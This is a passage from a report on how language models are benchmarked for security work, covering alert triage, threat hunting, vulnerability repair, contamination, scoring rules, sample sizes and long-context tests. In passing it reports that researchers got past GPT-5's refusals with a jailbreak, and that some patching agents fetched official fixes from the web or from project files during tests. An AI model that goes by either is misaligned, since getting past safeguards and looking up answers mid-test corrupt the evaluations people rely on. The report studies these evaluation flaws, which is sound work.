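AIDA missed seven attacks, compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt, but the debate between its agents didn't cause that improvement. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to dismiss a false alarm. It never asked for more evidence or caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, so the Strategist alone had found all 218 attacks that AIDA detected. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had the same 92.6% recall as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

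More thorough searching probably explains much of the gain. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before passing one on, while the other designs made about the same number in both cases. All of its attack investigations ended with at least some records. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have given it an advantage.

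The Adversary and Judge are still useful because they cut false alarms from 43 to 12. For a company with 10,000 alerts a day, that would mean about 300 fewer false alarms a day, which would save $6,000 at $20 per review. Running all of AIDA on those alerts would cost about $1,090.

### Most of the attacks were scans

The simple filter described earlier, which passes on every alert from two detection rules, would have done better than AIDA on this test. Both rules fire when the web server reports a request it can't fulfil, such as one for a page that doesn't exist. On a real website, broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors all day, so the filter would overwhelm the shop's analysts with false findings. ALERT-BENCH's sample contains no harmless alerts of this kind, so a system would lose nothing by treating every such error as an attack, and the test can't show whether AIDA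 would tell a customer's typing mistake from an attack.

Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two activities, with 126 from an attacker guessing page addresses and 94 from an attacker scanning WordPress for weaknesses. Of the other five, three came from scans of network services and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught one of these five. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a company would much rather miss one scan among thousands than an intruder who has just gained administrator rights.

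The researchers also tried AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, on a second recording that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and flagged two of 317 harmless ones. This is more encouraging than the main result, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 75%.

### Alerts that come with the evidence

Newer models did much better on SIABench, a test that Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built from two public collections of network traffic for *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Each of its 135 alerts comes with a recording of the relevant traffic, usually about 10,000 packets (the small units of data sent across a network). The model can use analysis tools on the recording, but it doesn't have to work out where to look.

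| Model | First collection: attacks | First collection: harmless | Second collection: attacks | Second collection: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5's accuracy was 98% on the first collection and 97.1% on the second. The second figure depends very little on the model's ability to recognise attacks, because only five of the 35 alerts were attacks. A program that dismissed all 35 would have been 85.7% accurate, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. All four models caught four of the five attacks, including GPT-4o-mini, which was right about fewer than half of the harmless alerts. With so few attacks in the test, each model's true recall could be anywhere from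 about 28% to 99%.

GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 80 harmless alerts, but that doesn't prove its false-positive rate is low enough for a real queue. A model with a rate of 3.7% would still have a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. At that rate, the company with 10,000 alerts a day would get about 370 false findings a day, and precision would be under 3%.

GPT-5 also refused some of SIABench's tasks as violations of OpenAI's policies. The researchers bypassed these refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A SOC that uses GPT-5 without a jailbreak could get a refusal instead of a verdict.

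SIABench also has 25 full incidents, with 229 questions about what the attacker did. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of an incident's questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in five. Many failures were the result of an earlier one. If a model can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, for example, it can't answer questions about what the PDF does.

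Training data probably doesn't explain these scores. GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions (85%) on four newer exercises, published after its training data ended. That is about the same as its score on the older incidents, though with only 20 questions, chance could have raised or lowered the result considerably.

### Hunting without an alert

Models did far worse when nobody told them where to start. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives a model a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert or hints. The model has to write SQL queries to find the malicious events and submit the exact time of each one. The logs come from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with dates and names changed so that a model can't simply recognise them.

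The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall for every ATT&CK tactic (an attacker's broad goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine). Opus 4.6 reached 50% for five of the 13 tactics. The other four, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, didn't reach it for any.

MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 46% success, which makes the result look less dramatic. This is probably an average over tactics instead of events, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 malicious events, 950 from one noisy step and ten from each of five quieter steps. A model that finds 13 events from the noisy step and five from each quieter step has found 3.8% of the events, but its average across the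 six steps is 42%.

A hunter also needs only one event to start an investigation, so a model could flag 3.8% of events and still alert the SOC to every attack. But Opus 4.6 missed some types of activity completely, and an attack made up of only those types would go unnoticed.

The pass mark therefore isn't a good substitute for a company's own requirement, because a model could fail it and still find at least one event in every attack, or pass it with so many false findings that nobody would read them. A SOC that hunts for intruders would learn more from counting the attacks in which the model found anything and the harmless events it flagged.

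The reference set also has a weakness, because it comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules that security teams share in a common format. It could mislabel harmless events that match a rule and malicious events that match none. A program that ran the same rules would presumably score close to 100%, much as Snyk Code did when it supplied its own reference set.

Kumar is chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOCs and benefits if general models look inadequate. In a Business Wire press release, Simbian claims 95% accuracy for its own work in customers' systems. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if one in 1,000 alerts were an attack, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate.

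### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 judged 132 of SIABench's 135 alerts correctly but didn't reach the pass mark for any tactic in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The model was the same, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and how the researchers scored them.

| Test | What the model gets | What it has to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench | An alert and a recording of the relevant traffic | One verdict | GPT-5 right on 98% |
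| ALERT-BENCH | An alert and a way to search four days of logs | One verdict | GPT-4.1 missed 40–70% of attacks in five common designs and 3% in AIDA |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Up to 135,000 log records and no alert | The time of every malicious event | Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of events |

In SIABench, somebody has already found the evidence. In ALERT-BENCH, the alert gives a time, a machine and a type of activity, but the model has to decide what else to look for. The hunter starts with only the logs and has to think of possible attacks before it can search for them.

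The wording of a question also affects how well a model does. GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, correctly answered 11 of SIABench's 12 questions about reconnaissance, the stage when attackers look for a way in. But some of those questions ask whether there is evidence of port scanning, a search for services that accept connections. GPT-4.1 had to recognise a scan without being asked about one, and often failed.

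Teams may be able to improve a threat hunt by breaking it into specific questions. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) divides the work into 30 tasks in a fixed order, from identifying the attacker to responding to the incident. Models that followed this sequence did better than models that planned their own investigation. However, a fixed sequence can miss attacks that its designers didn't think of, which are one of the main reasons for hunting.

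Newer models have also overtaken the ones that produced all these results. The most recent comparison is GreyNoise's *AI Cyber Index*, published on 12 November 2026. It tests 46 models on writing rules that detect malicious network traffic, writing rules that detect malicious files, and investigating recorded attacks. GreyNoise runs each rule on recorded data instead of having another model judge it. It also checks the evidence that models list against its own labelled records, and reports how often each model refuses, how long it takes and what it costs.

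The index should be most useful to a team that wants help writing detection rules, which the other three tests leave out. Its data come from GreyNoise's sensors on the public internet, which record how attackers look for a way in and what they do to the systems they reach. The activity of an intruder who already has an employee's password may look quite different. The index also has only 145 problems, or about 48 per task, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

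## How should a security test suite be built?

To build a useful test suite, a team has to choose which decision to test, collect cases, establish the correct answers, and keep those answers from the model. It also has to set the scoring rule before seeing any results, then run enough cases for the score to be meaningful. A mistake at any of these steps can change the result as much as switching to a better model.

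### Start with the decision

A security test suite should be based on a specific description of the model's job, such as "The model will close alerts it considers harmless, and nobody will look at them again." From this, testers can work out which error matters most and what the model should receive. "The model will help with alerts" is too vague to test. If the model will have to search the logs at work, it should have to search them in the test, because GPT-5 did very well when it was given the evidence but very badly when it had to find it.

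Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score. For CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues had Meta's Llama models write questions about malware logs and threat reports. Security experts then checked every question, leaving 609 on malware and 588 on 45 threat reports. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no wrong ones. Models from 2025 got 23–34% of the malware questions right, and 43–53% of the threat-report questions when they read the reports as images.

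Those scores are far better than guessing would achieve, even though they look low. The fair comparison is with the better guessing strategy, which is to tick one option per question. That would get 4.3% of the malware questions right, because 39% of them have a single right answer among nine options. Ticking a random number of options at random would get only 0.63% right.

A model may be able to answer some questions without the evidence. One of the paper's illustrative questions asks which Windows function most suggests process injection, in which malware hides its code inside another program. A model could know that without opening the log. Also running the test without the logs would show how much of the score depends on reading them. The test software needs checking too. Deason and colleagues had to correct their published results after Microsoft researchers reported a bug in the malware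 test.

In Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, an agent must query logs to answer questions about simulated attacks. This is closer to an investigation, although each question still implies that there is something to find.

Other tests require output that a security team could use directly. In *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, an agent reads threat reports, explores logs and writes detection rules for attacks staged on Linux machines and cloud services. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the highest reward of 16 models, 0.637. The reward includes points for good intermediate steps, so it doesn't mean that the rules caught 64% of the attacks.

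The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, covers finding and fixing flaws but not yet incident response. It combines 120 tasks in which a model audits and repairs a project, a set of expert-confirmed application flaws, and 131 tasks in which a model finds, reproduces and repairs memory errors in C and C++.

| Format | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
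|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model recognises the right conclusion | Whether it would reach that conclusion without seeing it listed |
| Questions over logs | It can find a particular fact | Whether it would know what to ask |
| Writing detection rules | It can turn a report into a working rule | How many false alarms the rule would raise in the company's own logs |
| Finding and fixing flaws | It can locate a flaw and change the code | Whether it can do so in the company's own code |

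### Pair each flaw with its repair

PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from public projects, pairs some vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The two versions may differ by only a line or two. Suppose one version of the shop's order page pastes Maria's text into the SQL command and the other sends it separately. A model that flags both is probably reacting to the database command itself. It would keep warning the developers after they had fixed the flaw, so they couldn't use its warnings to tell whether the code was still vulnerable.

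A model can get respectable scores on ordinary metrics without being able to tell vulnerable code from repaired code. If a test set pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, a model that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. If the model gets a point for each pair only when it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one, flagging everything scores zero, and tossing a coin for each function scores 25% on average.

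Models can also score well by using spurious features, which correlate with the right answer but have nothing to do with the flaw. For instance, if most of the vulnerable functions in a test came from one project, a model could learn to recognise that project's style. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on language models and security, describes earlier work on this problem by Niklas Risse, Marcel Böhme and others. In that work, models for finding vulnerabilities couldn't tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, and unrelated features were enough for top scores even after the researchers had removed the structure of the code.

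A team can run a similar check by removing the evidence and seeing whether the model's score falls. For alerts, the team would give the model only the name of the rule that fired. In ALERT-BENCH, the rule names alone would have identified nearly all the attacks.

Pairs of single functions are a flawed test because the code that makes a function safe may be somewhere else. A better pair contains the whole project before and after the repair. Half the items in any set of pairs are vulnerable, so the precision measured on them won't predict precision on a real project.

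### Establish the right answers

The tool under test shouldn't supply the reference set, as Snyk Code did when it scored 100% against its own findings. Labels from a single analyst aren't reliable enough either. In the earlier experiment, SOC employees correctly judged 83% of their own workplace's alarms. If one of them labelled the test, a perfect model would score about 83%, and a model that made the same mistakes as the analyst could score higher. Having two people label each case separately and then discuss their disagreements catches many errors, but not the ones they both make.

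Staged attacks largely avoid the problem because the testers know what they did. They still need to check the background activity, which could include a real intruder.

Even official repairs can be wrong. When building *PatchBench*, a test of agents that repair C and C++ programs, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected the developers' repair for every task. They discarded tasks where the repair didn't address the cause of the flaw. More often, the repair worked but included unrelated changes, which they removed.

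It also makes sense to run the correct answers through the scoring software. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, accepted a case only if the developers' own repair passed every check later used on a model's repair. A security team can do the same with alerts by submitting the correct verdicts and confirming that they get full marks.

### Keep the answers away from the model

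Contamination is the presence of test answers in a model's training data. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues trained a small model on some of the test cases. Including 20% of them raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the share included.

It is much harder to tell whether a commercial model has seen a public test. The researchers gave seven models the first half of each of 100 PrimeVul functions and 100 notes by developers about code changes, and asked them to complete the text. No model reproduced any of the originals. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might remember that a function is vulnerable without being able to reproduce its code.

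Shen and colleagues tested newer models and found more signs of memorisation. They measured how closely each model's repair resembled the developers' original in text and structure. About 25% of agents' repairs were similar enough to count as memorised, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent's tools. But similarity doesn't prove memorisation, because there may be only one obvious place for a missing length check, and an agent that can explore and run the program is more likely to find it.

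Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it did, so that memorised repairs would be useless. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still stopped the original crash, the simplest measure of success, in 97.2% of these tasks, compared with 97.3% in an older public test. The two tests contain different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the high score.

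Agents can also find the answers while the test is running. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes three examples from the work of Le and colleagues. One agent fetched the official fix from the web within its first four tool calls. Another copied a related fix from the project's history, and a third read a configuration file that pointed to the answer. A sensible developer would also search the project's history, so the fault lies with the test. Testers should remove these routes to the answer and read the logs of the agents' actions.

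A company has an advantage in building tests because no model should have seen its private code and alerts. Artificial Analysis keeps two of its three tests private for the same reason. Even a private test loses value if the team keeps adjusting the prompt until the score goes up, so the team should tune the prompt on one set of cases and save another for the final run.

### Settle the scoring rule in advance

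Shen and colleagues scored the same repairs by several rules. The loosest checks whether the repaired program still crashes on one proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. A stricter rule adds other crashing inputs, which software finds by altering the first one many times. A task counts as solved only if the repaired program also passes the project's own tests and behaves correctly on harmless inputs.

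| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashes tried | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The rule for counting a task as solved can change which model scores higher. In OpenHands, an open-source agent, GPT-5 beats Opus 4.8 under the loosest rule and loses to it under the strictest, although both gaps are small. Across all 11 agents, the loosest rule inflated the share of solved tasks by a factor of 1.83 on average.

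A repair can stop a crash and still be wrong. Le and colleagues give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible repair adds a check where the crash occurred and rejects any pair of inputs that aren't both text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should work. Only the test that PHP's developers added with their own repair catches the mistake. According to Pogorelec, the newest model that Le and colleagues tried stopped about 90% of the crashes, but its repairs passed the developers' tests for only about 61% of the flaws.

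A rule can also be too strict. The two-line rule in VulnBench 2.0 rejected many warnings that a developer could have used, and a test written by developers might reject a correct fix that differs slightly from the developers' own.

The rule also has to cover runs that produce no usable answer. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed the flaw correctly but also added a test that clashed with the one the harness tried to add, so the harness recorded a failure. Counting refusals, timeouts and harness errors separately makes such problems visible.

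### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of how well two models repair complex flaws. The researchers chose six recent flaws whose official repairs involved several files, functions or routes through the code. Each model tried to repair each flaw 20 times with every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working, for a total of 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official repair.

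The study's headline result was that 26% of the remaining repairs were fully correct. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the study and found that 86% blocked the supplied attack. Most of the difference comes from using different definitions of success.

| What counts as success | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Blocks the supplied attack | 86% |
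| Removes the flaw without adding another | 46% |
| Does so without harming normal behaviour | 26% |

The 86% figure is based on 3,067 repairs and the others on 6,080, so they aren't exactly comparable. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself considers 86% far too generous, because blocking one attack isn't a full repair.

The prompts affected the result too. Some included deliberate mistakes about the flaw's cause or how to fix it, to imitate a developer who had misunderstood the problem. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a revised account of the study, reports a success rate of 31% when the information was correct and 15% when it was incorrect. The 26% average therefore depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. It might still be more realistic than the 31% figure for a company whose bug reports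 are often wrong.

Trail of Bits also objected that some prompts prohibited testing and that the models ran at the default effort setting instead of the highest. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the models' performance. Such choices can have a large effect. In experiments by Le and colleagues, telling an agent how to build and test a C or C++ project raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points. These instructions helped much less in Go and Rust, where most projects use a standard method that the agent can work out for itself.

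The stated hypothesis also changed between the two accounts. In the August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected models to leave the flaw in place or add a new one more than 30% of the time, but 1Password's revised account gave the expected success rate as above 67%. The same results confirm the first prediction and refute the second, which is a good reason to write down the expected result before running a test.

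flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* makes the reasonable objection that the study has no human baseline. It adds that in the two projects where the paper allows a check, the first human repair was defective. But two failures out of two are still compatible with a human success rate as high as 78%, so they don't establish a baseline either.

The critics have interests of their own. 1Password had examined two repairs from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project, and Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in the project.

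A more basic problem is that the 6,480 attempts cover only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely between them. More attempts would measure the success rates on those six more precisely but would provide little evidence about other flaws. PatchBench, with 213 tasks from 32 projects, better shows how models handle C and C++ flaws in general. Its best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

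### How common these mistakes are

Hussain also argues that 1Password's study repeats pitfalls that Evertz and colleagues had already described. They reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The table lists seven of the nine and includes cases that the reviewers considered likely but couldn't confirm.

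| Pitfall | Papers affected (of 72) | Affected papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't identify the exact model version | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Applied conclusions to models not tested | 34 | 5 |
| Cut off long inputs | 24 | 10 |
| Used one prompt for every model, or a poor one | 23 | 5 |
| Models may have relied on spurious features | 22 | 2 |
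| Used labels from a model without checking them | 15 | 9 |

The other two pitfalls are training on web data without checking it for harmful material and training on text that other models wrote. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them. The count of possible contamination is less certain than the other counts because the reviewers inferred it in 27 of the 47 papers from the dates and public availability of the test data.

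A test result may be impossible to reproduce if the model version isn't identified. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts with two versions that a paper might call "GPT-4". One caught 82% of the hateful posts and the other 41%. A team should therefore record the exact version, date, prompt and effort setting.

A security test suite should record the length of every input, because a model can miss a flaw if the code that causes it is cut off. In three standard collections, about half the vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens and about 30% are longer than 1,024. Yet eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens. In CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the flaw comes after that limit, so it would be cut from such a model's input. Current models can easily read whole functions, but whole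 projects and long logs still cause problems.

### How many cases are enough?

If a model misses a fraction m of attacks, its chance of missing none in n independent cases is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of getting through 300 attacks without a miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation. A single miss increases the number of cases needed by more than half:

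| Recall to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.7% | 998 | 1,580 |
| 99.97% | 9,985 | About 15,800 |

Very small samples provide almost no information about a model's true recall. The range given earlier for SIABench's five attacks runs from 28% to 99% because a model with a true recall of 28% would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least four of the five, and a model with a recall of 99.5% would have about the same chance of missing at least one.

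These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. A model that misunderstands one threat report may get several questions about it wrong. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a grouped sample is worth by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. CyberSOCEval has about 13 questions per threat report. If ρ were 0.1, its 588 questions would be worth about 267 independent ones. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in its memory-error test by taking only one task from each project, which leaves 131 of the 920 available.

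Repeating a test on the same case shows whether the verdict changes, but it doesn't add new cases. A team should therefore estimate the uncertainty of the overall score by resampling whole attacks or reports instead of individual runs.

### A specification for alert triage

Suppose the company with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attacks, wants to know whether a model can close alerts without a person looking at them. A suite for that decision could look like this:

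| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 300 separate attacks on the company's own systems, staged or from past incidents, with 30 of each of ten types; one alert from each |
| Look-alikes | 300 harmless alerts, each from the same rule as one of the attack alerts |
| Ordinary queue | 10,000 alerts chosen at random from the past three months |
| Right answers | The testers' records for staged attacks; two analysts working separately for past incidents and look-alikes |
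| Access | The same log searches and time limits as at work, with no access to case notes or past verdicts |
| Prompt | Settled beforehand on older alerts that aren't in the suite |
| Runs | Five for each attack and look-alike, one for each alert in the queue |
| Scores | Attacks missed, look-alikes flagged, pairs judged correctly, verdicts that changed, and refusals or errors |

The look-alikes prevent a model from succeeding just by recognising a rule. The attack on the shop's search box would be paired with the O'Reilly search, and an attacker guessing page addresses with a customer following a broken link. Data theft could be paired with an administrator making a backup. The suite should also contain some inputs written to mislead the model.

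The random queue measures the false-positive rate under normal conditions. It would contain only about ten attacks, which is too few to measure recall, since even a model that caught all ten could have a miss rate as high as 26%. Nearly every alert is harmless, so analysts can score the queue by checking only the alerts the model flags. If it flags 110 and ten are attacks, the false-positive rate is about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. At $20 each, those checks cost $2,200, compared with $200,000 for reviewing the whole queue.

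The team can then calculate precision from the recall on the attack set and the false-positive rate and base rate in the queue.

Simple baselines show whether the model adds anything:

| Baseline | Attacks caught (of 300) | Look-alikes flagged (of 300) | Queue alerts flagged (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass everything on | 300 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Pass on 1% at random | About 3 | About 3 | About 100 |
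| Pass on every alert from the rules in the attack set | 300 | 300 | Depends on the rules |

The scores exclude accuracy because a model could do very well on it by closing every alert. The company should also test its current severity cut-off, the model without access to the logs, and its own analysts, who shouldn't know which alerts come from the test.

Thirty attacks of each type are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rule out a moderate one. If the model caught all 30 attacks of one type, its miss rate for that type could still be nearly 10%. A smaller company that can stage only 50 attacks in total could not rule out an overall miss rate of 5%, even if the model caught them all.

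Running the model on the whole suite would cost about $1,400, based on AIDA's cost of about 11 cents an alert in the earlier test. Having two analysts label the look-alikes would cost $12,000, and staging the attacks would probably cost much more. Most of that work only has to be done once. When the provider releases a new model, the company can run the same cases again and check only the queue alerts that no earlier run had flagged.

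## How should work on long code, reports and logs be tested?

To test a model on long inputs, a team should give it each case in a short version and several longer ones, then count how many cases it gets right in the short version but wrong in the longer ones. The shop's code might come to 400,000 tokens. A model with a one-million-token context window can take in all of that code but may still overlook the one line that matters, or fail to connect that line with another 300,000 tokens away.

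### Nominal and usable length

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest input at which a model meets a chosen level of reliability on a given kind of work. One model can therefore have many effective lengths. It might reliably find a single fact in 128,000 tokens but need a much shorter input to make a code change that depends on several files.

The newest models are very good at finding single facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. In conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. In conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, they scored 96.3% and 73.8%.

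Moving the same flaw to different places in a long input is a good way to find out where a model overlooks things. Earlier models often missed material in the middle (the "lost in the middle" effect). But in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved 15 flaws through code files of up to 25,000 characters and found that models such as GPT-4o most often missed the ones near the end of the longest files. Those models are obsolete, and 25,000 characters is only about 7,000 tokens, so neither pattern is a safe guide to where a current model will fail.

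### What makes a long input hard

Tracing a customer's text through the shop's files means following a chain of links, which is harder than finding one fact. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested this skill by giving eight models the reference lists of scientific papers, mixed with unrelated text to fill 200,000 tokens, and asking questions such as whether a chain of citations connected two papers. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83–87% of questions correctly when the chains had up to 16 papers, but 59% when they had 32. When the chains had 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, so they did no better than guessing.

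Some models seem to stop searching early if "no" is an acceptable answer. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right paper 68% of the time. When the researchers added the option "none of these", which was always wrong, Luna's score fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. A model that looks for flaws or judges alerts always has such an option, because it can report that it found nothing.

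Length itself had no clear effect. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With at most 100 questions at each length, the results are also compatible with a real fall of 20 points.

Text that resembles the target may reduce a model's accuracy more than length does. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text. With neutral filler, a small Qwen model gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When sentences about other secret codes filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

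A likely reason is the way models distribute attention, the weight they give to each token they have read. They turn a score, s, for each token into a share of the total:

share for the evidence = exp(s of the evidence) ÷ (the sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Suppose the evidence is one token with an attention score of 10. It would keep 75% of the attention among a thousand unrelated tokens that score 2 each, but only 25% among five near-copies that score 9.5 each.

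However, some of Liu's filler sentences gave a second code for the river, so the question had no single right answer. On inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested were 97–100% accurate when the input had no such contradiction and 25–52% accurate when it did. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much similar but compatible sentences reduce accuracy on long inputs.

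Neutral text can also do harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could make Qwen3.5-27B write 18% less reasoning, and that longer inputs cut it by half. Accuracy fell most on medium and hard mathematics problems. Such text may therefore do little damage when a model looks up a fact but more when it has to work something out.

A long task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on programming tasks that needed a growing number of connected repairs. Prompts grew little after the fourth level of difficulty, but scores kept falling. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short selections of log evidence and tested whether they could tell how far an attack had progressed. The best model chose the right answer out of four in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A team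 that tested only long logs might blame length for mistakes that the model would also make on short ones.

### Four ways to handle a long input

| Method | What the model reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read it whole | Everything, in one call | Details among similar material |
| Chunk it | Every part, but in separate calls | Anything that depends on two pieces |
| Retrieve selected parts | Whatever a search or program picks out | Anything the selection leaves out |
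| Let an agent search | Whatever the model decides to open | Places it never thinks to look |

Giving a model the full text avoids leaving out evidence, but the extra text can distract it. *Representation Matters* (2026) found that prompts containing a graph of a program's structure gave worse results when they also included its source code. In 191 cases the prompts with source code were too long and the software truncated them, but even when everything fitted, a model could focus on the wrong code.

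Retrieval keeps the input short. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that lets a model request a program slice, which contains only the code connected to a suspicious line, instead of reading all 8,000 functions in a project. But errors in the analysis that produces the slice can make it wrong. Li and colleagues found that about 15% of the false findings from one version of RepoAudit came from missed branches or a wrong map of the data flow, which led the model to judge paths through the code that didn't exist.

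For logs, *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) compared retrieval with sending as many raw records as would fit. Only 22 to 158 of the 3,694 records fit. With only these records, the models identified the victim's computer but missed the attackers' servers, which appeared later in the log. Retrieval did better, but the comparison shows only the danger of cutting off a log, since no model read the whole log.

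An agent can trace a suspected flaw from one file to the next, but it may pursue a different one on the next run. *Antaeus* (2026) compared agents with its own method, which examines every function on a list. Antaeus found 20 of 35 known flaws, and the best alternative found 13. Flaws that Antaeus found at least once turned up in more than 85% of its runs on average, compared with less than 60% for each agent. Antaeus also reported more false findings than the agents, partly because it examined more code.

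### 29 pieces and 406 pairs

Suppose the shop splits its 400,000 tokens into pieces of 16,000, each of which repeats the last 2,000 tokens of the one before. Each new piece starts 14,000 tokens after the previous one, so the number of pieces is

(400,000 − 2,000) ÷ 14,000 = 28.4, rounded up to 29

The 29 pieces form 29 × 28 ÷ 2 = 406 pairs, and a flaw could have its source in one piece of any pair and its sink in the other. The overlap helps only with the 28 pairs of neighbouring pieces, because the other 378 pairs have no text in common.

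If the source and the sink are d tokens apart, where d is between 2,000 and 16,000, the chance that at least one piece contains both is about

(16,000 − d) ÷ 14,000

| Tokens between source and sink | Chance that one piece contains both |
|---|---|
| 2,000 or fewer | 100% |
| 5,000 | 79% |
| 9,000 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 29% |
| 16,000 or more | 0% |

The shop could have the model read every pair of pieces together, but that would take about 12.8 million tokens, 32 times the size of the code, and the model would still miss a flaw spread across three distant pieces. Having the model take notes on each piece and then compare the notes would use fewer tokens. That works only if the notes include the relevant code, and the model may leave out a function that only passes text along because it seems unimportant.

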